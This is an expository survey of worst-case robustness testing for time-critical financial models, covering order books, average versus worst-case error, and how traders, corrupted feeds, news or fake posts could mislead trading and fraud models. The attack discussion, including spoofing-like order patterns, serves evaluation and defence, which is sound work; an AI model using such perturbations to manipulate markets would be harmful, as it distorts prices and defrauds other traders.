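# Worst-case robustness evaluation of time-critical financial models

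## What time-critical financial models do and how they are usually tested

A worst-case robustness evaluation measures how badly a machine-learning model performs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. In finance, it matters most for time-critical models, whose output triggers an action, such as an order to buy shares, before a person could review it. Trading firms use these models to forecast prices over the next seconds or minutes, and banks use them to approve or block card payments. Developers usually judge them by average-case accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions on a sample of ordinary data, and by the profit they would have made on past prices. These tests don't cover inputs designed to mislead the model.

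### From the data feed to the order

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes most automated trading systems as working in three steps. Software cleans and condenses the raw market data, a prediction model (the alpha model) forecasts the price, and execution rules convert the forecast into an order. Traders once wrote the prediction rules by hand as well. Machine learning has replaced many of those, but most execution rules remain fixed, so they act on a wrong forecast without an independent estimate of the price.

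In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, for example, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) built and attacked models that predict short-term movements in share prices. The data feed supplies a snapshot of the best waiting orders for a share every hundredth of a second. Software reduces each snapshot to an average price and passes the last 60 seconds to the model as a series of 6,000 numbers. The model then classifies the next ten seconds as a rise above a set threshold, a fall below one, or no significant change.

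A full trading system then applies execution rules to the forecast. If the forecast is "up", the system might send a buy order after accounting for transaction costs, the order's place in the queue, delays and regulation. The exchange adds the order to its list or fills it, and the next snapshot, which every other trader's system also receives, shows the change.

Other systems use coarser data. Nehemya and colleagues' models take 25 one-minute price records, condensed into 17 features, and forecast whether the price will be higher or lower five minutes later.

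### The order book

The list of waiting orders is the order book. Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2024), in *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting*, distinguish three kinds of message that change it. A limit order offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price and waits until someone accepts. A market order trades at once at the best price available, and a cancellation removes a waiting order. An invented book with three price levels on each side might look like this:

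| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 200 |

The best buy price is $9.99 and the best sell price is $10.01. The two-cent gap between them is the spread, and the halfway point, $10.00, is the mid-price, which most forecasting models try to predict. A market order to buy 300 shares would take the 200 at $10.01 and another 100 at $10.02, raising the best sell price to $10.02 and the mid-price to $10.005.

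The size-weighted average price in the models of Goldblum and colleagues uses the whole table. It multiplies each price by the number of shares waiting there, adds up the results for both sides, and divides by the total number of shares:

SWA = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

For this book, the average is $20,003 divided by 2,000 shares, or $10.0015. The researchers used ten price levels on each side. Now suppose a trader offers another 500 shares at $10.03 and nobody buys them. The mid-price stays at $10.00, but the average rises to $10.0072. The extra supply raises the average because it adds weight to a high price, although one would expect more supply to push the price down. A model that takes the average as its input therefore responds to orders that never trade.

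### Why no person can step in

In *Event History Over Scale* (2026), Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues report that their model with 7,203 parameters takes a median of 0.48 milliseconds per forecast on one thread of a laptop processor, excluding the time to prepare the data and send the order. Their shortest forecast for Apple shares looks about half a second ahead on average, so the period it covers would be over before a person had read it. The time available varies by share. Briola and colleagues found that ten updates of the order book took less than a second in 92% of cases for Apple and in 46% for the cable company Charter Communications.

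Competition pushes toward still less delay. In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) timed fifteen forecasting models at between 0.08 and 3.9 milliseconds and considered those that took more than a millisecond potentially too slow for high-frequency trading. People still set the limits beforehand and examine the records afterwards. Nehemya and colleagues point out that a change in a trading program's behaviour is therefore visible only in retrospect, which may be too late. Unstable automated trading has already contributed to major market events, including the 2010 "flash crash".

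Trading is the best-studied use of time-critical financial models, but they are also used to screen payments for fraud. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists transaction blocking among the automated actions that model outputs trigger with little human oversight. A payment model scores a purchase while the customer waits at the till. It can wrongly block an honest customer's purchase or miss a fraud, in which case the money is gone before anyone investigates. Fraudsters have a reason to mislead the model, and they choose the amount, merchant and time of the payment.

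### The usual tests

Developers first measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning data they kept out of training. The order of the days matters with market data, because a model trained on Thursday's data has an unfair advantage in forecasting Wednesday. Goldblum and colleagues trained on the first 16 trading days of a month and tested on the last four.

Plain accuracy misleads when one outcome dominates. Schaurecker and colleagues also studied a European electricity market, where the price stayed flat in about 70% of the training samples at the shortest horizon. A model that always forecast "flat" would be about 70% accurate on those samples but useless. They therefore report macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's forecasts of a class that were right) and recall (the share of true cases of the class that the model found) for each class, then averages the three classes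 with equal weight. Constant "flat" forecasts score only about 0.26 on the electricity data and 0.19 on Apple shares. The best model scored 0.667 on Apple at the half-second horizon and 0.400 at a horizon ten times as long. The researchers caution that no live system could reach exactly these scores, because the boundary between "flat" and "up" was set using price changes from the whole test period.

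Held-out data from the same market and the same two weeks is also an easy test. For years researchers compared models on one public dataset, which covers five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010. The best reported scores passed 88%. Prata and colleagues ran fifteen of these models on US shares from July 2021 and February 2022, and all of them did significantly worse.

Another limitation of accuracy is that it counts all errors alike. A trader may only miss an opportunity if a model forecasts "flat" before a rise, but may lose money if it forecasts "down". Briola and colleagues measured these errors separately for a well-known neural network called DeepLOB. At the shortest horizon, it labelled 29% of true rises as falls for shares whose spread is usually many cents wide, and 14% for shares whose spread is usually at the one-cent minimum. They argue that standard machine-learning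 scores are inadequate for order-book forecasts, and propose measuring how often a model's forecasts would get a complete transaction right, from opening a position to closing it.

Directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get "up" or "down" right, is simpler and closer to what a trader wants. But it ignores the size of the move, so a model can be right on many small moves and wrong on the few large ones that determine the month's profit or loss.

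A backtest measures the profit of a trading strategy by simulating it on recorded market data, which does not react to the strategy's orders. Byrd and Balch (2019), in *Intra-day Equity Price Prediction using Deep Learning*, ran one on the 500 most-traded US shares. To trade each month, they trained their models on twelve earlier months and tuned them on the month in between. The strategy put equal sums into shares it expected to rise and into bets against shares it expected to fall. Up to September 2008, their neural network earned an average of 4.6 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or 93.5% in total. After that it lost 0.4 basis points a day. The strategy had been getting gradually less profitable since the test period began in 2003, which the average and total for those years do not show.

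A backtest also misses the effect of the strategy's own trades on prices, because the recorded prices do not respond to them. In the invented book above, buying 300 shares raised the best sell price by a cent, so a second purchase would have cost more. *From orders to prices* (2020), a study of order-book data from the German exchange system XETRA, lists this effect and the cost of placing orders as reasons why its forecasts might not make money in practice.

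Two summary figures usually accompany a backtest. The Sharpe ratio is the average return, minus what a safe investment would have paid, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Ignoring the safe return, a strategy that earned 4.6 basis points a day with a standard deviation of 50 would have a ratio of about 1.5 over a year. A strategy that gains a little every day but collapses under some rare condition will have an excellent ratio in any backtest whose data doesn't include that condition. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. An account that grows from $100 to $120 and then drops to $90 has a drawdown of 25%. Maximum drawdown is the closest of the usual measures to a worst case, but it reflects only the worst fall in the historical data.

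### Accuracy figures close to chance

The accuracy of price models looks poor by the standards of image recognition. The models of Goldblum and colleagues were right 34% to 37% of the time when choosing among three roughly equal classes, where guessing gives 33.3%. Those of Nehemya and colleagues were right about 66% to 68% of the time when choosing between two classes, where guessing gives 50%. The two studies also used different data and horizons, so their accuracy figures cannot be used to rank the models.

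A model that is right only slightly more than half the time can be profitable over many trades. Suppose every trade wins or loses the same amount g, the model is right with probability p, and each trade costs c. The expected profit per trade is (2p − 1)g − c. With p at 51% and no costs, 10,000 independent trades earn 200g on average, with a standard deviation of about 100g, so the trader will usually make a profit. Costs raise the break-even accuracy to p = ½ + c/(2g), so a model forecasting moves of 10 basis points at a cost of 2 basis points per trade must be right 60% of the time.

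A directional accuracy above 50% can support a profitable strategy, as Nehemya and colleagues note, but it does not guarantee one. In the backtest by Byrd and Balch, 57.7% of the neural network's trades were right in the profitable years, and 51.9% were still right in the later years, when the strategy lost money. Fits that would look negligible elsewhere count as strong for very short-term returns. *From orders to prices* describes forecasts that explain just over 2% of the variation in these returns as an extraordinarily good fit.

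A trader can also act only on forecasts to which the model assigns a high probability, in which case overall accuracy understates the quality of the trades. How much this helps depends on the stock. Briola and colleagues found that 31% of forecasts for stocks with one-cent spreads met a 90% probability cut-off, while almost none for stocks with wide spreads met a 70% cut-off.

The accuracies of 34% to 37% are close to the one third expected from guessing. With 10,000 test samples, the standard error is about half a point, so the best of these models is clearly above chance, but the weakest, a linear model for the chipmaker Nvidia, beats chance by 0.8 points, less than two standard errors. Goldblum and colleagues built the models as a testbed and did not try to match trading firms' own systems. If accuracy falls far below one third under attack, the altered inputs are pushing the model toward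 wrong answers.

### Chosen errors and the two aims

A perturbation is a small change to a model's input. Random perturbations occur all the time, such as when an unrelated trader adds 500 shares to the book. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody chose because it causes an error, and it can be far smaller than the random noise a model tolerates. The usual explanation, which Zeng and colleagues take from early work on image classifiers, is that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In a model that adds up 6,000 inputs with equal weight, random nudges mostly cancel out, and their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If every nudge pushes the output the wrong way, the effects add up in full, and the total is about 77 times as large. A trader who can only place orders has less freedom to choose the nudges, but the same principle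 applies.

Goldblum and colleagues gave two reasons for studying such inputs in trading, and both recur in later work. The first is reliability. Past data contain only the conditions that occurred, so the researchers proposed using attacks to generate artificial market conditions under which a model behaves badly, either before a firm deploys it or while the firm investigates a failure. The attacks are used here to find instabilities, so this reason applies even if no real attacker exists.

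Their second reason is that a real attacker may exist. Anyone may place an order in a market, and the exchange delivers it to other traders' models as genuine data, whereas someone trying to fool a camera has to alter a physical object in a way that still works when photographed. The market attacker has to keep the orders cheap and inconspicuous, cannot know future prices, and seldom knows how the other trader's model works.

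Zeng and colleagues' 2026 survey restates the pair as a "dual need". Evaluators should assess how robust and reliable time-critical financial models are under worst-case conditions, and should anticipate and prevent manipulation that could distort markets, produce unfair profits or threaten the stability of the system. The aim of prevention is a considerable change from the 2021 paper, which examined whether such manipulation was feasible.

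One experiment rarely works equally well for finding a model's instabilities and for judging whether an attack is a real security threat. To find instabilities, an evaluator can give the simulated attacker full knowledge of the model and of the whole minute of data, including its end. Goldblum and colleagues began that way and said those attacks posed no real security threat. To judge the real threat, they had to compute one pattern of orders in advance, apply it to market data it had not been fitted to, and test it on models other than the one used to design it.

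## Average error and worst-case error compared

An evaluator can measure average error and worst-case error on the same model and market data. Both start from a loss, which in machine learning is a measure of how wrong a prediction is, not an amount of money. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

### The two formulas

Write f for the model, x for an input such as a minute of prices, y for what happened next, and L for the loss. The average error is the expected loss over the data:

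average error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

E stands for the average over all the inputs the model could meet, which evaluators estimate from a test sample. For the worst-case error, the evaluator first fixes the feasible set S, which contains every perturbation δ that an adversary could supposedly make. For each input, the evaluator takes the largest loss that any perturbation in S can cause, and then averages these largest losses:

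worst-case error = E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) calls the average error the standard risk and the worst-case error the adversarial risk. With the 1-or-0 loss, the average error is one minus the accuracy. If S, the set of allowed changes to the input, includes no change, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average error. A price model that is right 36% of the time therefore has an average error of 64%, and an adversary can raise the error by at most 36 percentage points.

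The worst-case error is still an average over inputs, and only the choice of perturbation is worst-case. Take an invented model, four market snapshots and three orders that an adversary might place:

| Snapshot | No order | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | right | wrong | right |
| C | right | right | right | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

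Without interference, the model is wrong only on D, so its average error is 25%. Picking one of the four columns at random for each snapshot gives an expected error of 37.5%. An adversary who picks the most damaging order for each snapshot raises the error to 75%, but one who must commit to a single order before seeing the snapshot reaches only 50%. For the same reason, a universal perturbation usually does less damage than one fitted to each input.

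The same definition covers numerical forecasts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, applied it to six large forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. The study's feasible set limits both the share of time steps an adversary may change and the size of each change. The true future values are unknown during an attack, so the untargeted search maximizes the difference from the model's undisturbed forecast.

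They express the damage as the rise in error divided by the error before the attack. This ratio can mislead. A model whose error rises from 0.1% of the price to 0.4% has a ratio of 3, while one whose error rises from 2% to 6% has a ratio of 2, although the second model now has a far larger error. They therefore also plot the absolute error against the budget.

### Between random noise and the worst case

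A firm that tests its model with random orders replaces the maximum in the second formula with an average over random perturbations. The result lies between the other two in the table above, but a single noise test does not show how close it is to either. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put noise and the worst case on one scale. For each input, they raise the loss under every perturbation to a power q, average, and take the q-th root:

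(E over δ of [ L(f(x + δ), y)^q ])^(1/q)

At q = 1, this measure is the average error under random noise. As q grows, larger losses get more weight, and in the limit the measure equals the maximum loss. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally likely perturbations cause a loss of 0.1 and the last causes a loss of 10. The measure is 0.2 at q = 1, 1.0 at q = 2, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues measured this on image classifiers, including two trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other on perturbations chosen to mislead it. Lower figures are better:

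| Training | q = 1 (random noise) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Search for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On chosen perturbations | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

A developer who tested only with random noise would choose the ordinary model. The ranking has already reversed at q = 10, and in the last column the ordinary model's loss is about 13 times as high. In finance, relying on average and noise tests can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model as well as underestimate the error.

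Robey and colleagues point out that the power q has no everyday meaning, which makes it hard to choose a value, and they propose a tolerance instead. They count an input as safe if the model is right under at least 99% of random perturbations, or whatever share the evaluator chooses. Their ordinary classifier got 94.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs right and was safe on 79.2% of them. It got only 1.25% right when a search chose damaging perturbations of the same maximum size.

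### Six thousand small changes

A linear model shows how gaps between average and worst-case error can arise. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and forecasts a rise if this score is above zero. Suppose every weight has the same size m and each input can change by at most e.

If a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by e, each change shifts the score by e·m in a random direction. The shifts average zero and their variances add, so the typical size of the total is e·m·√n. Someone who knows the signs of the weights can choose all n changes to push the score the same way, for a total of e·m·n. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this second figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The ratio of the second total to the first is √n, which gives the factor of about 77 for models with 6,000 inputs, such as those of Goldblum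 and colleagues.

Suppose m is 0.01 and e is 0.001, so that each change shifts the score by 0.00001. The score is 0.01, which means "up", and the forecast changes if the score falls to zero or below. This requires 1,000 more downward shifts than upward ones, so at least 3,500 of the 6,000 random changes must lower the score. That is as likely as getting at least 3,500 heads in 6,000 tosses of a fair coin, where the typical deviation from 3,000 is only 39. The probability is less than one in 10³⁶, so a noise test would almost certainly never show the forecast changing. The aligned changes lower the score by 0.06, six times what is needed, and would still change the forecast at a fifth of the size.

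When weights differ in size, as they do in real models, the aligned shift is e times the sum of their absolute values, and the typical random shift is e times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the first to the second reaches √n only when all weights are the same size. A model that relies almost entirely on the last 100 prices has a ratio of about 10.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Because the model is linear, its worst perturbation is known exactly. The error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction.

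Researchers dispute whether near-linearity also explains the failures of neural networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output of the networks tested was less linear in the damaging directions than in random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The square-root rule rests on a weaker condition. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that when the boundary between two classes curves only slightly, random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest damaging change before it causes an error. Their estimates closely matched measurements on several deep image networks.

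### Why the order book lowers the ratio

A trader cannot set 6,000 prices one by one. In Goldblum and colleagues' simulation, an order stays in the book and affects every later snapshot until a trade occurs at its price. Order sizes are whole numbers of shares. However many shares the trader adds, the size-weighted average price stays between the lowest and highest of the snapshot's twenty prices.

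Suppose, as a simplification, that each change lasts one second, or 100 snapshots, so the minute contains 60 separate changes instead of 6,000. If all of them push the score down, the total is the same as before, but random changes cancel less well. Their typical total rises from 77 single shifts to 100·√60, or about 775, and the ratio of the worst-case total to the typical total falls from 77 to 7.7. In the numerical example, the forecast now changes when 35 or more of the 60 random changes push the score down, which happens about 12% of the time. A noise test with a few dozen runs would probably find this weakness.

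Fawzi and colleagues found a similar rule for an adversary who can move the input only in k randomly drawn directions. The smallest damaging change is then √(n/k) times as large as it would be if the adversary could move the input in any direction. Random noise has to be √n times as large, so the restricted adversary can still do damage with a change about √k times smaller than noise. If k is 1% of n, the restriction makes the smallest damaging change only ten times as large. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) also reports a predictable trade-off between the budget and the number of directions available. In a market, the directions depend on where a trader can place orders and are not random, so the rule gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

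The ratio also depends on how often the data are sampled. The same minute recorded once a second has 60 inputs and a ratio of at most 7.7. A figure of 77 is therefore not a fixed property of a market. Evaluators need to compare noise and chosen perturbations under the rules that traders face.

### Rare failures in a test sample

Some failures need no perturbation, only an unusual input. Imagine a model that, on one ordinary input in a million, forecasts a crash in a calm market with great confidence. A test on 10,000 independent inputs, the sample size Goldblum and colleagues used, misses this failure with probability

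(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

If a failure occurs in one of every million predictions on average, a model that makes a million predictions a day will fail about once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is 63% on a given day and above 99% over a five-day week. A million predictions a day is a modest number for a time-critical financial model. One that issued a forecast every hundredth of a second would make 2.34 million in a trading day of six and a half hours.

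A test with no failures does not rule out rare ones. If 10,000 independent inputs produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million predictions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator needs about three million independent inputs with no failures.

This is harder with market data because the inputs are seldom independent. Goldblum and colleagues drew their 10,000 one-minute samples from the first hour of four trading days. Those four hours contain only 240 minutes, so each second appears in about 42 samples on average. A condition that did not arise in those hours cannot appear in the test, however many samples the evaluator draws.

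How often a failure occurs by chance hardly matters to an adversary. If the model forecasts a crash whenever large sell orders sit at two particular price levels, a trader who learns this can place those orders and trigger the failure whenever they can afford to, even if it would occur by chance only once a day.

### A search gives only a lower bound

For a linear model with a simple limit on each input, the evaluator can calculate the worst perturbation directly. For a neural network, the number of possible perturbations is usually far too large to check, and the evaluator has to run a search. Whatever perturbation the search returns belongs to the feasible set, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum:

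loss found by the search ≤ true worst-case loss

Evaluators measure worst-case error by searching for the input that causes the largest error. The search may miss that input, so the error they report is a lower bound on the true worst case. They also measure robust accuracy with a search, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain against the best possible adversary.

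A successful search proves that the model is not robust within the feasible set, since the evaluator can show the perturbation and the wrong forecast. If a search fails, the model may be robust or the search may be poor. Goldblum and colleagues tested different types of network with a gradient search, which follows the slope of the loss. On all three shares they studied, the search did the least damage to the LSTM, a network that processes a series one step at a time. On Ford shares, it lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 14.6 points and a simpler network's by 29.3 points.

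The researchers then tried patterns of orders they had computed in advance on other models. The pattern from the simpler network misled that network on 36.1% of inputs tested and the LSTM on 40.5%. The LSTM was the most easily misled of the three model types in this test. Goldblum and colleagues attribute its earlier result to gradient masking, meaning that the gradients guiding the search carry little information about where the errors lie.

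Random sampling is much worse at finding rare high losses than sampling that moves toward them. Rice and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, using the same model. At q = 1,000, a setting that gives high losses heavy weight, 2,000 random perturbations per image gave an estimated loss of 0.268, while the method that moves toward high losses gave 4.456. At q = 1, where rare high losses have little effect, both methods gave 0.043.

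An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several different searches and keeping the worst result for each input. In the invented table of snapshots, a search that tried only order 2 would find an error of 50%, as would one that tried only order 3. Keeping the worse result for each snapshot gives the true worst-case error of 75%. Evaluators who report a low worst-case error should therefore state which searches they ran and for how long.

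### Finance's own measures of bad outcomes

Banks had measures for rare financial losses long before anyone attacked a neural network. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond that point. Suppose a trading desk loses $2 million, $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $13 million on its five worst days out of 200 (2.5%). Its value at risk at the 97.5% level is about $2 million and its expected shortfall is $5 million. If the worst day had cost $113 million, the value at risk would be the same, but the expected shortfall would be $25 million.

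Bank regulators now rely on expected shortfall. Under the Bank for International Settlements' *Calculation of expected shortfall*, banks that use their own models must compute it daily at the 97.5% level, for the whole bank and for each trading desk.

Expected shortfall also gives a scale between average and worst-case error. Robey and colleagues average the loss over the worst share ρ of random perturbations around each input. When ρ is 100%, this is the random-noise error, and as ρ shrinks toward zero, it approaches the worst case. A risk manager may find "the average over the worst 5% of perturbations" easier to interpret than a power q.

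Value at risk and expected shortfall depend on the probabilities of outcomes, whereas worst-case error involves no probabilities once the evaluator has fixed the feasible set. The closest measure in finance is maximum loss, which Studer (1999), in *Risk measurement with maximum loss*, defines as the worst case within a given set of scenarios, the "trust region". He computes it for larger and larger regions, which yields a path of worst-case scenarios. Similarly, an evaluator can plot a model's worst-case error against a growing perturbation budget.

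If the trust region contains 97.5% of the probability, losses exceed the maximum loss at most 2.5% of the time, so maximum loss is at least as large as value at risk at the 97.5% level. Maximum loss does not measure how bad the scenarios outside the region are.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) turned this idea into a test for banks in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. They describe a scenario by a few economic variables and measure its distance from the expected scenario in standard deviations, taking correlations into account. A fall in output together with a fall in interest rates counts as closer if the two usually move together. The test then searches all scenarios within a distance k for the one with the lowest expected profit. The plausibility limit k corresponds to the budget.

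In one test, a model portfolio held 100 loans of €10,000 each, which the borrowers had taken out in Swiss francs. The expected profit was €16,001. In a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrinks by 3%, which is 5.42 standard deviations from the expected case, the profit was still €15,950. A worst-case search found a scenario at the same distance with a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulation required for the portfolio. The hand-picked scenario had stressed the wrong variable, because these loans depend almost entirely on the exchange rate.

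The results for different limits were as follows:

| Plausibility limit k (standard deviations) | Lowest expected profit |
|---|---|
| 2 | €15,400 |
| 4 | −€26,084 |
| 6 | −€136,000 |

At a limit of 2, the worst scenario is a weaker franc, which reduces the euro value of the bank's interest margin. At 4 and 6, the worst is a stronger franc, which makes the debts more expensive in euros and drives borrowers into default. Similarly, an evaluation of a trading model can mislead if it tests one small budget and extrapolates, since the most damaging perturbation at a larger budget may be of a different kind.

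Changing one variable at a time would also have understated the loss. At the limit of 4, the separate effects of the exchange rate, interest rate and output add up to only 65.8% of the loss, and the rest comes from the variables moving together.

Breuer and colleagues also found a way to keep the maximum loss from depending on how many variables describe a portfolio. Earlier work had defined the plausible region as one that contains a fixed probability, such as 95%. Under that rule, a risk manager who describes the same bonds with 310 variables instead of 150 gets a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. Limiting the distance in standard deviations removes the effect. Evaluators of trading models can run into a similar problem, and a budget in dollars of orders helps avoid it because the budget does not change when the developer records prices more often.

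A bank bases its limit on plausible scenarios on past data, since nobody chooses a recession in order to hurt a particular loan portfolio. An adversary, however, can choose a pattern of orders that has never occurred before if it is cheap enough. For manipulation, the limit should therefore depend more on cost and the rules of the exchange than on historical frequency.

### The objection that worst-case figures are too pessimistic

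Many researchers accept the formulas but doubt that the results can guide decisions. Rice and colleagues report the common criticism that worst-case robustness focuses "too much" on the worst case, and add that it may overstate the risk from perturbations that have practically no chance of occurring. Robey and colleagues call training against the worst case overly conservative. For a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, they prove that a linear model with many inputs can withstand any fixed share of perturbations below 100% while losing almost no accuracy. Withstanding all of them lowers accuracy by an amount that does not shrink as the number of inputs grows.

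According to slides from Austria's central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank, worst-case scenarios based on judgement are often too implausible to make bank managers act. A trading desk might likewise not act on a report that its model could perform far below chance, if that would require an adversary who knows the model's parameters and the next minute of prices.

The objection is right about such reports, but the problem is the feasible set. An evaluator can remove the impossible knowledge, lower the budget, and take the maximum error over the remaining perturbations. Ignoring a small share of perturbations instead fails against an adversary who searches for exactly that share. For example, Robey and colleagues used their method to train a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right under at least 99% of random perturbations for 88.6% of the photographs, the best score of any method they tried.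 When they searched for damaging perturbations, the same classifier was right on 0.71% of the photographs.

Manipulators also have a motive to look for the inputs that cause the worst errors. Traders have long practised spoofing, which is faking supply or demand with orders they intend to cancel, and the United States banned it in 2010. Goldblum and colleagues note that the attacks they computed resemble spoofing. Zeng and colleagues describe chains in which a model's output automatically rebalances a portfolio or shifts a risk limit, and in which outputs are later fed back in as inputs. An absurd forecast can pass through such a chain before anyone sees it.

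The choice between models also depends on how often attacks happen, which neither point establishes. Suppose model A has an average error of 45% and a worst-case error of 90%, while model B has 46% and 60%. If an adversary interferes with a share p of the predictions, the expected error is 45 + 45p for A and 46 + 14p for B. Model B is better once p exceeds about 3.2%, or about 13 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The threshold is lower if errors that an adversary chooses cost more than ordinary ones.

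A firm that thinks 13 minutes of interference a day is unlikely could reasonably keep model A. But it cannot estimate p from past records alone, because p depends on which model the firm uses. Traders who discover that A is easy to mislead have a reason to mislead it again.

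## What an adversary is allowed to change in the test

Worst-case error depends on both the model and the feasible set, which is the set of changes an adversary is allowed to make. If the set contains no changes, the worst-case error equals the average error. If it allows every possible input, the adversary can replace the data with whatever produces a wrong forecast, so the worst-case error is 100% for any model that doesn't always give the same answer. For example, Goldblum and colleagues lowered the accuracy of their simpler neural network on Ford shares by 29.3 points when they could add up to $100,000 of chosen orders to each input. With unlimited changes, they could have lowered its accuracy to zero.

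To define the set of allowed changes, an evaluator has to decide which data the adversary can reach, what they know, when they must act, how much they can change and what they want. For example, a trader might want another firm's model, like the ones Goldblum and colleagues built, to forecast a fall in Ford shares.

### The channel

The adversary is a trader who can only place orders like anyone else, which rules out most conceivable changes to the data. Goldblum and colleagues let their adversary add whole numbers of shares at the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, but not remove other people's orders or alter a price. Analysts usually discard orders at prices beyond these, so those orders would not reach the model.

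Nehemya and colleagues studied an adversary who alters price records on their way from a broker to a trading system. An intruder may tap the connection to one firm. If the broker is dishonest or hacked, all its clients can receive the altered records. Because this adversary changes recorded prices directly, they need no capital for orders, but they do need a break-in or an accomplice. Some trading systems also filter out abrupt changes.

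An adversary may also attack through the news that a trading system reads. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) assumes an adversary who alters headlines about one company, either as their writer or by tampering with them between the publisher and the trading system. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of trading agents built on large language models, assumes an adversary with $3 who publishes a single post.

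In payment screening, the model's input is the adversary's own transactions. Zeng and colleagues describe experiments by Fursov and colleagues (2021) in which changing one or two records in a sequence was often enough to change a model's output. Some of these attacks replaced existing records and others added new ones. The attacks that add records are more realistic for payment screening, because a card holder can make further payments but cannot rewrite past ones.

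| Channel | What the adversary can change | Whose models receive it | What the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own orders | Number of shares waiting at visible prices | Everyone who uses the exchange's data | Capital, and tolerance for orders that fill |
| Corrupted feed | Recorded prices and volumes | One firm, or all clients of a broker | A break-in or a dishonest broker |
| Published text | Headlines and posts | Every system that collects the text | Access to a publisher, or just an account |
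| Own transactions | Amount, merchant and time of new payments | The bank that screens the payments | An account and money to spend |

### Knowledge and time

The strongest adversary knows the model's parameters, the whole input and the correct answer. It needs the correct answer to search for changes that push the forecast away from it. Here the correct answer is whether the price will rise, and a trader who knew that could profit without misleading anyone.

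The Ford trader has none of this and must train a substitute model, then hope that a pattern built on it transfers. In *The Black Tuesday Attack*, a position paper without experiments, Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) argue that such transfer is likely because investment firms train on much the same public data. Nehemya and colleagues note that few trading programs are open source, so inexperienced traders may end up with similar models. A test with full knowledge of the parameters is still worth running because a firm cannot be sure its model will stay secret.

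Time is a harder limit. By the time an adversary has computed a perturbation for the current data, prices have moved. Write z for what the adversary has seen when they must act, and L for the loss under the perturbation δ. There are then three versions of the worst case:

- fixed in advance: max over δ of E[ L ]
- chosen on what the adversary has seen: E[ max over δ of E[ L | z ] ]
- chosen with full knowledge of input and outcome: E[ max over δ of L ]

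Each error is at least as large as the one before. In the invented table of four snapshots in the previous section, committing to one order in advance gave an error of 50%, and full knowledge gave 75%.

Both trading studies used patterns prepared in advance. Goldblum and colleagues specified the orders in their sequence by distance from the best price, so a trader could place the sequence at any price level. Nehemya and colleagues fitted their pattern to 120 samples from three days in January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks. The samples included equal numbers of rises and falls, because a pattern meant to make a model predict "up" might otherwise turn an existing "up" prediction into "down".

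A prepared pattern also has to line up with the data the model reads. If a system like that of Nehemya and colleagues forecasts every minute, each forecast reuses 24 of the previous forecast's 25 one-minute records, and each altered record that remains moves one place earlier in the input. The researchers tested separately sampled windows, so their results don't show whether the pattern still works after this shift. An evaluator can check by applying the pattern to a continuous stream of data.

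Hofweber and colleagues expect an adversary who revises the plan as prices move to do better than one who follows a fixed pattern, but they say nobody has studied this properly. If they are right, a test that uses only fixed patterns understates what a fast trader could do. The middle formula covers adversaries who revise their plans.

### One altered record

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) restricted the adversary much further. Their adversary can make only an ephemeral perturbation, which is a small change to a single time unit of the data, such as one day's record, that looks like a transmission error. The adversary intercepts data between the broker and the trading system, knows nothing about the system's internal workings, and cannot work out the best day or the best size for the change.

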